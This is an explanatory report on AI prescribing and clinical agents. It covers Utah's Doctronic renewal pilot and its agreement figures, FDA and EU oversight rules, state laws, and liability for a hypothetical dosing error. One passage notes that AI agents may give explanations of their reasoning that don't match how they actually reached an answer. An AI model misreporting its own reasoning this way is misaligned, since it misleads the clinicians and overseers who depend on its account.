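The first results for renewals, covering five months, came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. Critics say the system lacks this kind of information.

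The company has publicly cited a figure of 97% agreement, which counts a renewal as agreement if either of two doctors accepted it. A second doctor reviewed those disputed cases and agreed with the AI in about two-thirds of them, which raised the figure from 91% to 97%.

Doctronic sought a second opinion only when the first doctor disagreed with the AI. A second opinion is a reasonable way to deal with a strict reviewer, but seeking one only after a disagreement can raise the agreement rate and not lower it. Suppose second doctors had reviewed every recommended renewal and, like the first doctors, objected to 9%. Both doctors objected to about 3%, so the second doctors would have objected to another 6% that the first had approved. Both would then have accepted about 85% of the renewals. That figure could be higher if the second doctors were more lenient, but 91% is a fairer summary of how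 often one doctor agreed with the AI.

These doctors worked for Doctronic and judged whether a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't learn about the ibuprofen, a reviewer could approve the renewal in good faith and the case would count in the AI's favour. The doctors asked for more information often enough to show that they weren't approving everything automatically, but nobody has measured how many problems they missed because the AI's interview hadn't brought them up.

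Results for a longer period became public in October, when the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained Doctronic's reports to the state and KUER published them. According to Nonalgorithmic, which relayed the figures, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both doctors disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

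Fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests is at most 26%, far below the 72% in the May data. The two percentages were probably calculated differently. The 72% may leave out people who abandoned the interview, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that wasn't on the list. A sharp rise in escalations over the summer could also explain part of the gap. The AI didn't complete about three-quarters of the renewals requested, which is a poor result for a service meant to spare patients a delay, though it may be good for safety if most of those requests went to a doctor who could help.

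If doctors reviewed nearly 600 renewals, the 13 safety concerns amount to about 2.2%, close to the 3% of cases in the earlier data in which neither doctor accepted the AI's recommendation. The two figures may largely reflect the same kind of case. In the first phase, a doctor could stop a renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the 13 concerns don't mean that the AI harmed 13 patients.

These figures do give a rough idea of what prior review prevents. Without it, about 22 of every 1,000 renewals would go out with problems that two doctors would have objected to. A monthly sample of 5–10% would include one or two of the 22. Many of the 22 would probably do no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the disagreements ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". But the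 page predates most of the nine months of data, and the risk ratings came from analyses that Doctronic supplied.

Doctronic also reports no adverse events. If one in 200 renewals caused serious harm, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 600. The company has to report only the harms it learns about, and a patient who bleeds three months later may never connect the bleeding with the renewal. A doctor had also approved these renewals, so the lack of reported harm in the first phase can't show what the AI would do alone.

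There is no comparison with ordinary renewals, so it is unclear whether two doctors would object to, say, 2% or 5% of the refills that a busy clinic approves. Independent reviewers could find out by judging a mixture of renewals from Doctronic and from clinics, with full health records and without knowing the source of each. The state has begun a review of Doctronic's figures. Nonalgorithmic describes this review as the work of ten volunteer clinicians rather than an official auditor. If the clinicians see only the AI's interviews, they will lack the same information that the first reviewers lacked.

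There is even less evidence of benefit. The Office has heard reports of convenient hours, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories, but in the spring it had no robust evidence of benefits and planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle cites an estimate that 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States result from people not taking their medicines, and he attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. Crediting the pilot with preventing any of these deaths would first require evidence that its patients miss fewer doses.

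The next decision may be how often the system should escalate cases. The reviewing doctors considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious, or about 9% of all cases. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The Office has called the caution welcome in a new system and wrote that it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Once prior review ends, any change to the escalation threshold will deserve as much scrutiny as a move between phases.

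### Doctronic's terms and insurance

Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, and the agreement preserves the legal remedies of anyone the system harms. But when the Office reviewed the company's terms of service in May, it found a clause asserting that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a denial that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A renewal initially cost $4, so the limit would have been $200 for nearly everyone.

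The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals because, it reasoned, Doctronic was exercising the kind of judgement for which a doctor could be sued. At the end of August, Jaiswal and colleagues still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration, which keeps a dispute out of court and prevents patients from suing as a group. A court might refuse to enforce such terms, but a patient would have to pay a lawyer to find out, and patients who can't bring a claim would get little benefit from the insurance.

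The agreement also exempts the AI from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic must log the system's decisions for review, so the evidence should exist, but the agreement gives the patient no equivalent right to see it.

### The FDA stays out

Utah can suspend its own rules, but the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law and responsible for any federal permits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts told the Associated Press that this includes Doctronic's system. The company's executives regard the system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They declined to say whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

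The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the pilot can continue without a federal judgement on whether the software is safe. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argues that the agency can't ignore software that takes over the clinician's role in prescribing. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, proposes treating such systems more like clinicians by requiring them to meet a common set of standards before use. Licensing of that kind would set the minimum performance requirements that Utah's agreement with Doctronic lacks.

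### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah has extended the same approach to other companies. Legion Health's AI can renew some psychiatric drugs, but patients with any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy go to a clinician. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists a pilot by August AI and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on to the state's experiment.

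Legion's review is due to loosen in the same stages as Doctronic's, but it counts requests instead of patients.

| Company | What the AI may do | Clinician approves first | Clinician reviews afterwards | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health | Renew some psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |

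The Doctronic row follows the signed agreement.

On 5 October, Utah began a pilot with Nolla Health, whose AI can issue initial prescriptions for acne. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) describes this as the first state-regulated way for an AI to issue such prescriptions, and reports that doctors must still review every case.

A renewal relies on a clinician who once examined the patient, made a diagnosis and chose the drug. Nolla's AI has no such earlier decision to rely on, so it takes over more of the work. The doctor who reviews its cases must therefore judge whether the patient has acne, as well as whether the drug is suitable.

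## Laws that require a clinician to be able to review the advice

Utah had to waive its rules before Doctronic's agents could renew prescriptions. Elsewhere, lawmakers have mostly assumed a clinician decides, but that assumption is too vague to enforce, so they have written more specific tests. US federal law exempts some software from medical device regulation if a health professional can check the basis of its advice. The European Union will require companies to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. A few US states go further and require clinicians to review the advice.

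### The US exemption

In the United States, software intended for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and its maker needs the FDA's permission to sell it unless the risk is low. Congress created an exception in 2016. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, clinical decision support is not a device if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

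| Condition | What the software must do | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data | Avoid acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing | Measuring a tumour on a scan |
| Information | Display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | Relying on genetic data with no established relevance |
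| Recommendation | Support or advise a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement | Advising a patient |
| Review | Enable the professional to review the basis of the advice independently, so as not to rely primarily on it | Ranking treatments without providing the studies behind the ranking |

The review condition is about the software's intended purpose, so a company can meet it by giving doctors what they need to check the advice properly, even if some never do.

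In two of the FDA's examples, a program's exemption depends on the material it gives the doctor. One program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It can qualify for the exemption if it provides the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, identifies the studies that best match the patient and lists the drugs' warnings. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but the FDA treats it as a device because it omits the full reports and doesn't identify the best-matching studies.

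### What changed in 2026

Critics complained that the FDA's 2022 guidance was too strict. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the critics included the current chairman of the Senate health committee, and that they accused the agency of adding conditions Congress had not written. The FDA replaced the guidance in January 2026.

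| Type of software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives one specific recommendation | Generally a device | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
| Predicts a patient's risk of a disease | Generally a device | Same leniency for some long-term risks, but not for a heart attack in the next 24 hours |
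| Supports urgent decisions | Device, because it fails the recommendation condition | Device, because it fails the review condition |

The FDA has promised not to enforce the rules for software that gives a single recommendation. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

The FDA says that a program can meet the recommendation condition if it takes a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and returns a ranked list of treatments. For the man with atrial fibrillation, a draft containing only "rivaroxaban 20 mg once daily" probably doesn't qualify for the new leniency toward single recommendations, because apixaban is also a reasonable choice for him. The leniency makes sense when there is only one good option, since adding implausible alternatives would waste the doctor's time. But the company has to judge when that is the case, and a doctor who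 sees one option can't tell which others the software excluded.

Moving urgency to the review condition made little practical difference, because software has to meet all four conditions. It did give the FDA a clearer reason to regulate software for urgent decisions, since a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check the advice. The agency had to reissue the guidance on 29 January to delete text that still treated urgency under the recommendation condition.

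Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the FDA did not ask for public comment first.

In August, the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. Its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper rates risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The FDA also asked whether agents need extra scrutiny when they carry out several steps, use outside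 tools and leave people fewer chances to review their work.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less of an instruction, which would close an easy loophole. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper leaves open which functions count as devices, so companies must still rely on the January guidance to determine whether their agents are exempt.

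The paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

### Three designs under the US rule

Agents that draft a plan for a tumour board have the best chance of an exemption. The readers are specialists who usually have time to check the draft, and a ranked list of options leaves the choice to them. The agents would have to work from written reports and test results, and draw on sources such as guidelines and published studies. A plan that rests only on what a language model learned in training would be hard to defend, because nobody could identify the sources behind it.

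Whether the software qualifies for the exemption may depend on who uses it. In its examples, the FDA assumes that the intended users are trained to assess the evidence. Oncologists should be able to judge a comparison of two cancer trials, but the family doctors in the Ukrainian study might not. A company that sold the same drafts to rural clinics without a board would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

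The agent that Ferber and colleagues built, which outlined tumours and calculated their growth, would fail the data condition because it analyses scans, however clear its explanations were. The FDA has regulated image software as a device for many years. Although a radiologist can check an outline by looking at the scan, which may be easier than checking a long written argument, many of the doctors who receive such measurements are not radiologists and have to take them on trust.

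The rule doesn't necessarily make the whole team of agents a device. The FDA accepts that one product can combine regulated and unregulated functions, and it counts the findings of legally marketed image software as ordinary medical information. An authorised program could therefore measure the tumour and pass the result to an exempt agent that drafts the plan. Similarly, software can remain exempt when a doctor enters the mutation found by an authorised test, but software that works from the raw file of a patient's genetic variants is a device.

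Google's video agents would also fail the data condition. The FDA counts any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose as a medical image, even if nobody took it for that purpose. Its examples of devices include software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough.

The exemption covers only advice to health professionals, so an agent that advises patients directly is a device. In Google's Boston study, for example, AMIE gave patients a list of possible diagnoses. A doctor watched the chat, but the patients still received the advice. The FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products, and companies can also apply for permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc in December 2025 that holds a conversation but follows a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising.

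g-AMIE fits the exemption better, because it withholds advice from the patient and sends its plan to a doctor. However, it interviews people whose problems may turn out to be urgent, such as the woman whose vomit looked like coffee grounds. An obvious improvement would be an alarm that alerts a doctor to possible internal bleeding. The FDA treats software that detects a life-threatening condition and raises an alarm as a device, so adding the alarm would probably bring that part of g-AMIE under regulation. This gives a company a reason to leave out a useful safety feature, or at least to delay it.

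### Reviewing advice from several agents

A doctor advised by one simple program can check the facts of the case against the program's rule. When several agents work on a case, one may have summarised the record, another chosen the guideline and a third dropped an option before the doctor sees the draft. A log of every message between the agents would give investigators a full history, but few doctors could read it during a working day. If a plan rested on 40 claims and each took 30 seconds to check, the review would take 20 minutes, longer than the Ukrainian board took to decide a case without software.

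The agents' account of their reasoning may also be unreliable, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. A doctor can more reliably check whether the evidence supports the recommendation than reconstruct what the agents did.

The FDA's guidance provides a good start. It recommends identifying the inputs, the version or date of each guideline, and any missing or unexpected data, and explaining how the logic applies to the patient. It also warns against information overload and suggests showing the most important information first. For the man with atrial fibrillation, a usable record might fit on half a page:

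| Entry | Content for this patient |
| --- | --- |
| Facts used, with dates | Age 74; creatinine 1.4 mg/dL, last week; weight 78 kg, two years ago |
| Facts not found | Current weight; medicines bought without a prescription |
| Calculation | Cockcroft–Gault, 51 mL/min |
| Rule and source | 20 mg above 50 mL/min, 15 mg at 50 or below; US rivaroxaban label, 2026 |
| What would change the advice | A weight of 76 kg or less |
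| Other options | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily |
| Disagreements between agents | None, but all used the same recorded weight |

The weight threshold comes from solving the dosing formula for a clearance of 50:

weight = 50 × 72 × 1.4 ÷ (140 − 74) = 76.4 kg

This entry goes beyond the FDA's recommendations and may be the most useful one in the record. It shows the doctor which fact is most likely to change the dose, and that fact can be checked on a scale in a minute. Software can easily produce such thresholds when the advice follows a formula. For a cancer plan, an agent could instead name the finding the plan depends on, such as whether a tumour has invaded a blood vessel, and link to the radiologist's report.

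The links need to lead to the original documents. A record built instead from g-AMIE's read-back, for example, would have left out the patient's ibuprofen. A linked document may also fail to support the advice, as happened with the faulty references from Ferber and colleagues' agent.

A hospital should also keep a fuller technical log for investigations, including the version of each model and prompt, the searches the agents ran, and what the doctor changed. Doctors wouldn't need to see it for every patient. But without it, nobody could tell whether an error came from the record, an agent or the doctor, particularly if the developer had since updated the model.

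### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a doctor can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An outside organisation called a notified body must then assess it before it can be sold. The same drafting agents could therefore need this assessment in the EU even if they are exempt from device regulation in the US.

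The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds a second set of duties. It classifies an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside assessment. That covers most software that advises on diagnosis or treatment. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

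- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Other articles of the Act require the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Authority matters because a junior doctor who has to justify every override to a manager may not be free to override the system, even when the software allows it.

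Article 14 requires oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it doesn't require a doctor to approve each recommendation. An agent that handled routine cases and escalated the rest might comply, although a regulator could reasonably demand prior review for a drug with a narrow margin of safety. The duty on automation bias is also modest because it covers only awareness of the bias, and the experiment with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan showed that awareness doesn't remove it.

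These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards and the assessment system were behind schedule. Under the amended *Article 113* of the AI Act, systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because they fall under the product laws in Annex I have until 2 August 2028.

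AI in medical devices must comply with the European Union's AI Act by 2 August 2028, a year later than the previous deadline of August 2027. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), names the two medical device regulations among the laws in Section A of Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also gives the 2028 date for AI in medical devices.

Emergency triage may be an exception. Annex III lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, and some of these are also medical devices. Under the amendment, a system in both categories follows the assessment procedure in device law. It is less clear which of the two dates applies, so a cautious company would prepare for December 2027.

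The European Commission could also narrow the Article 14 duties for devices before they take effect, because the amendment lets it limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Lawmakers moved machinery out of the group of products that must follow the full high-risk rules directly but left medical devices in it, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* calls a "partial compromise". Device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error, but it doesn't mention automation bias, so the Commission would have to explain why it gives equivalent protection.

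Until 2028, European patients rely mainly on device law and on the EU's data protection law, which restricts significant decisions made by automated processing alone. Employers already have a separate duty to promote knowledge of AI among staff, but the amendment weakened it. They previously had to ensure sufficient knowledge, and now must take measures that support it.

### State laws on the clinician's decision

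US states license clinicians, so they can regulate how clinicians use software as well as how companies design it. Texas regulates clinicians' use of AI through SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025. Practitioners may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record, but they must stay within the scope of their licence, tell the patient about the AI and review the records it creates. The review must follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

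Texas therefore requires an actual review, whereas the federal exemption requires only that a review be possible. The Texas statute is less specific about what the doctor must compare the record with. A doctor could read a well-written note from start to finish and still miss an outdated patient weight. The rule would be stronger if it required the doctor to check the main facts against their sources.

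Illinois set a stricter rule for mental health in its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself or communicate with clients therapeutically. They must also review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation it generates. An arrangement like Therabot's, in which staff monitor a chatbot's replies and step in when necessary, would probably be unlawful in Illinois if offered as therapy.

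The Illinois law bans live conversations rather than requiring someone to supervise them. The ban protects people in crisis from harmful replies that a supervisor would see too late. It also rules out a service that might help people who can't find or afford a therapist, even if later trials show that the service is safe.

California has two narrower laws. AB 3030 requires clinics to label messages about a patient's health that generative AI has written, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. This exemption encourages clinics to have messages reviewed, but the incentive is useful only if the reviewer reads carefully. Under SB 1120, insurers can use AI to assess requests for care, but only a qualified licensed professional can refuse a request as medically unnecessary.

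### Whether anyone does the review

The best argument for these laws is that they make software easier to check. A company that wants the US exemption has to disclose the software's inputs and sources, and a clinician can use them to find an error that no regulator would have anticipated. The exemption also spares the makers of simple tools, such as drug interaction warnings, a costly approval process. A clinician may also know something about the patient that is missing from the data and that no assessment before sale can supply.

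The main criticism of these laws is that they assume clinicians will review the advice, which they may not do. In its guidance, the FDA recognises automation bias but links it mainly to urgent decisions. Yet flawed advice misled the doctors in the Pakistani experiment even though they had more than 12 minutes for each case. Showing the basis of the advice may even backfire, as the citations in the skin trial suggest.

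This matters more for exempt software than for devices, because the FDA's device requirements, including those on monitoring after sale, don't apply to it. If doctors approve the drafts without checking them, the main federal safeguard is gone and the agency may never find out. The August discussion paper includes the idea of having clinicians regularly review samples of a product's real output, but such a rule for devices would not cover exempt software.

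Lawmakers could ask for evidence that the review works, since they can't force doctors to pay attention. The FDA already suggests that some companies may need usability tests to show that they meet the review condition. A company could plant errors in 50 of 500 drafts, give all 500 to the kind of doctors who will use the product, and count how many errors they catch and how many sound drafts they make worse. Doctors who know they are in a test will probably be more careful than usual, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one.

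Hospitals could use their logs to check ordinary practice more easily. If a doctor approves a three-page plan eight seconds after opening it, the doctor did not meaningfully review it. A longer delay is much weaker evidence that the doctor did, since the doctor may have been on the phone.

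## Who answers when a recommendation harms a patient

When a bad recommendation gets past the device rules and the reviewing clinician, liability law determines who pays. In most of the United States that is still the doctor or the hospital. Suppose the 74-year-old man with atrial fibrillation is a patient at an American hospital where an agent drafts prescriptions. The agent uses his old weight and a creatinine result from fourteen months ago, although last week's result is in the record. It calculates a clearance of 65 mL/min and proposes rivaroxaban 20 mg. A doctor approves the draft, but the right dose is 15 mg. Six weeks later the man bleeds from his stomach and spends nine days in hospital.

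A patient harmed by a recommendation could sue the doctor, the hospital, the developer that built the agent, or the company that supplied its language model, with a different kind of claim against each.

### The doctor and the hospital

To win a negligence claim against the doctor, the man must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured him as a result. The standard of care is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician, and other doctors usually testify about what it requires. Nobody would dispute the duty here. The man has a good case that the doctor fell below the standard, because a competent prescriber checks the latest kidney result before dosing a drug that the kidneys clear.

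The doctor could reply that the draft gave a clearance without dates and that most colleagues would have relied on it. The American Medical Association, the largest association of doctors in the country, worries about such cases. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the association's example of a plausible recommendation that is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis and that the doctor may be unable to verify. That defence is stronger for a doctor who sees only a summary than for this one, who could have opened the record.

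If the hospital employs the doctor, it must also pay for the doctor's negligence at work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. But many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors. To hold the hospital liable for a contractor's negligence, the patient would usually have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as part of its own staff.

The hospital itself can also be negligent, for example by installing the agent without testing it or by giving doctors too little time to check its drafts. Many hospitals may be open to such claims. Medical Brief quotes Derek Angus, lead author of a 2025 report from a *JAMA* meeting on medical AI, recounting a point raised there: "The tools that are most adopted have been least evaluated."

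A hospital is liable as an employer only if an employee was careless, and in law a software agent is neither an employee nor a person. If the agent had renewed the prescription with no doctor involved, the man would have to prove that the hospital deployed the agent carelessly or that the product was defective.

### The developer and the model supplier

Product liability covers injuries from defective products. In most US states, the man could argue that the agent had a design defect because a safer design was available at reasonable cost. That should be easy to show, since a developer can make an agent use the newest result and print its date. He could also argue that the developer failed to warn that the agent might use old data.

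The developer has several defences that the maker of an ordinary consumer product lacks. Some American courts have treated software as a service or as information rather than as a product. Courts also often hold that the maker of a drug or device needs to warn only the doctor, who is then supposed to protect the patient. If a device has gone through the FDA's most demanding approval process, federal law blocks most state claims about its design. Few programs go through that process, and software that is exempt from device regulation does not get this protection.

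The model supplier is less directly connected to the injury. Under US law, the maker of a sound component is not usually liable when another company uses it to build a defective product. If the developer's code fetched only the old creatinine result, the model made no error. If the code fetched both results and the model used the wrong one, the man has a stronger argument against the supplier, but the supplier can say that it never offered the model as a safe prescriber. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, barred tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Only a technical log could show whether the error was in the code or the model.

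The man signed none of the contracts between these companies, but they affect who ends up paying. Suppose a court awards him $600,000, the hospital pays, and the software licence limits the developer's liability to one year's fee of $80,000. The hospital is left with $520,000 even if the developer caused most of the harm. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* says this is currently a buyer's market and advises customers to bargain for indemnification (a promise to cover their losses), adequate insurance for the developer, and terms of use without disclaimers. The insurance matters because a start-up with no money can't honour an indemnity without it. Doctors also have reason to check their own malpractice policies, because the insurer may not have considered AI when it wrote them.

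### Proving that the error caused the bleed

The man must also prove that the mistake caused his injury, which may be the hardest part of his case. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the mistake. The developer's lawyer could rerun the dosing formula, correcting one number at a time. With last week's creatinine and the old weight, the man's clearance is 51 mL/min. With the old creatinine and his true weight, it is 58. Both are above 50, so correcting either number alone would still have produced a 20 mg dose. The developer, which used the old kidney result, and the clinic, which didn't weigh him, can therefore each argue that its own mistake made no difference because of the other's.

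When two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone, American courts generally hold whoever started each fire responsible. The man's lawyer would ask the court to apply the same rule here.

Next comes the medical question, because patients also bleed on the right dose. The study of apixaban in advanced kidney disease found 4.9 bleeding events per 100 person-years on the higher dose and 2.9 on the lower one. If the dose explains the whole difference, the share of bleeds on the higher dose that it caused is:

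(4.9 − 2.9) ÷ 4.9 = 41%

A civil court asks whether the error more likely than not caused the harm. The error must account for more than 50% of the patient's risk, which means it must have more than doubled that risk. On the apixaban figures alone he would lose, and his own figure is probably lower, because the higher dose in that study was double the lower one, whereas he took only a third more than he should have. He would need evidence about his own body, such as an unusually high drug level in blood taken when he arrived at the hospital. The ibuprofen could also have caused the bleed by itself, and a jury might reduce his award for not mentioning it, unless he can show that nobody asked.

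He may never get that far, because he has to find a lawyer first. NSO lists the severity of the harm and how attractive the case is to lawyers among the factors that determine a patient's chance of redress. This man recovered in nine days and is probably retired with no lost wages, so his damages are modest. Experts on drugs and software are expensive. Liability can work badly as a safety system for errors like this one, which may be common but seldom lead to a lawsuit.

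### Following or overriding the advice

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how a court would probably treat a doctor who followed or rejected AI advice. A patient who comes to no harm has no claim, which leaves four combinations:

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Likely result if the patient is harmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
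| Standard care, and right | Rejects it | Liable |
| Standard care, but wrong for this patient | Follows it | Not liable |
| Unusual care, and right | Rejects it | Not liable |
| Unusual care, and wrong | Follows it | Liable |

In every row, only the doctor who gives standard care is legally safe, whatever the AI advised. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest use of AI is to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. A doctor who acted on this conclusion would ignore the software whenever its advice was better than standard care, which is when it could help patients most.

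The man with atrial fibrillation is hard to place in the table. The draft's 20 mg is the standard dose for the clearance of 65 it lists, but not for his true clearance. Because the doctor followed advice that looked standard, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable doctor would have noticed that the listed clearance was wrong. A doctor who overrode the draft and prescribed 15 mg, the labelled dose for his true clearance, would be in a much better position, even if the patient then had a stroke. A sentence in the record about last week's result would help prove that the lower dose was correct.

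Medical Economics (2025) suggests that the standard of care may also come to include AI, so that a doctor who doesn't use a good tool could be negligent. American courts have required more than common practice in the past. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a court held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking radios that could have warned of a storm, although few tugs carried them.

Doctors can influence what the standard becomes. In *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Ridley reports that Price and colleagues urged doctors to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much to trust it. They also wanted professional societies to publish guidelines for evaluating AI recommendations. A guideline saying that prescribers should check the date of every kidney result would help the man's lawyer and protect doctors who had checked.

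### Mock jurors and decided cases

Price and colleagues were predicting what courts would do. Two experiments have tested how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions of a story about a doctor whose treatment harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected it and gave standard care had no similar advantage over those who accepted it. This result is more favourable to the use of AI than the table suggests, since jurors seem willing to forgive a doctor for following unusual advice.

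Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, tested disagreement more directly. More than 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The figures are the shares who sided with the patient:

| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
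| --- | --- | --- |
| There was no AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 64% |
| AI missed it too, and how often it misses things | 34% | 56% |
| AI found it | 73% | 79% |
| AI found it, and how often it raises false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Radiologists who missed something the AI had found fared about 14 to 17 percentage points worse than those who had no AI. When the AI missed it too, there was no clear benefit over having no AI, since the differences could be due to chance. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case, but the effect in the cancer case could also be due to chance. A defence lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear how many false alarms the doctor had to deal with.

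The doctor who approved the man's 20 mg most resembles the radiologist who missed a finding that the AI also missed, so having followed the software's advice would probably be a weak defence. The results also give doctors a reason, on top of automation bias, to accept advice they doubt, because rejecting advice that turns out to be right looks bad in court. A doctor who rejects 40 false alarms and one true one will be sued over the true one, despite having judged well overall.

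In both experiments, people individually judged brief stories. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate, and most malpractice claims end without a trial. The studies are still informative about settlements, because lawyers settle based on what they expect a jury to do.

Court decisions are scarce. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) identified 51 US cases about software that had allegedly injured patients, but most involved older kinds of software and reveal little about how courts will treat agents. In one of the closest cases, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems*, decided by the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023, a man died after a screening program for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other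 courts follow that reasoning, a contract the patient never saw could protect developers from liability.

But developers don't always win early. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a federal appeals court revived a claim that a confusing order-entry screen had left a surgical patient without the oxygen monitoring the doctor intended. A draft that displays a clearance without its date could invite a similar argument that the way the software presented the facts misled the doctor.

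### Who the parties think should pay

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for dividing liability for clinical AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), it assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA's principle, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm.

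For the man who bled, the principle would divide responsibility roughly like this:

| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent used a fourteen-month-old creatinine | Developer |
| The draft showed no dates | Developer, or the hospital that accepted the design |
| Nobody weighed him | Hospital |
| Nobody opened last week's result | Doctor, given enough time |
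| Nobody asked about ibuprofen | Whoever took the history, human or agent |

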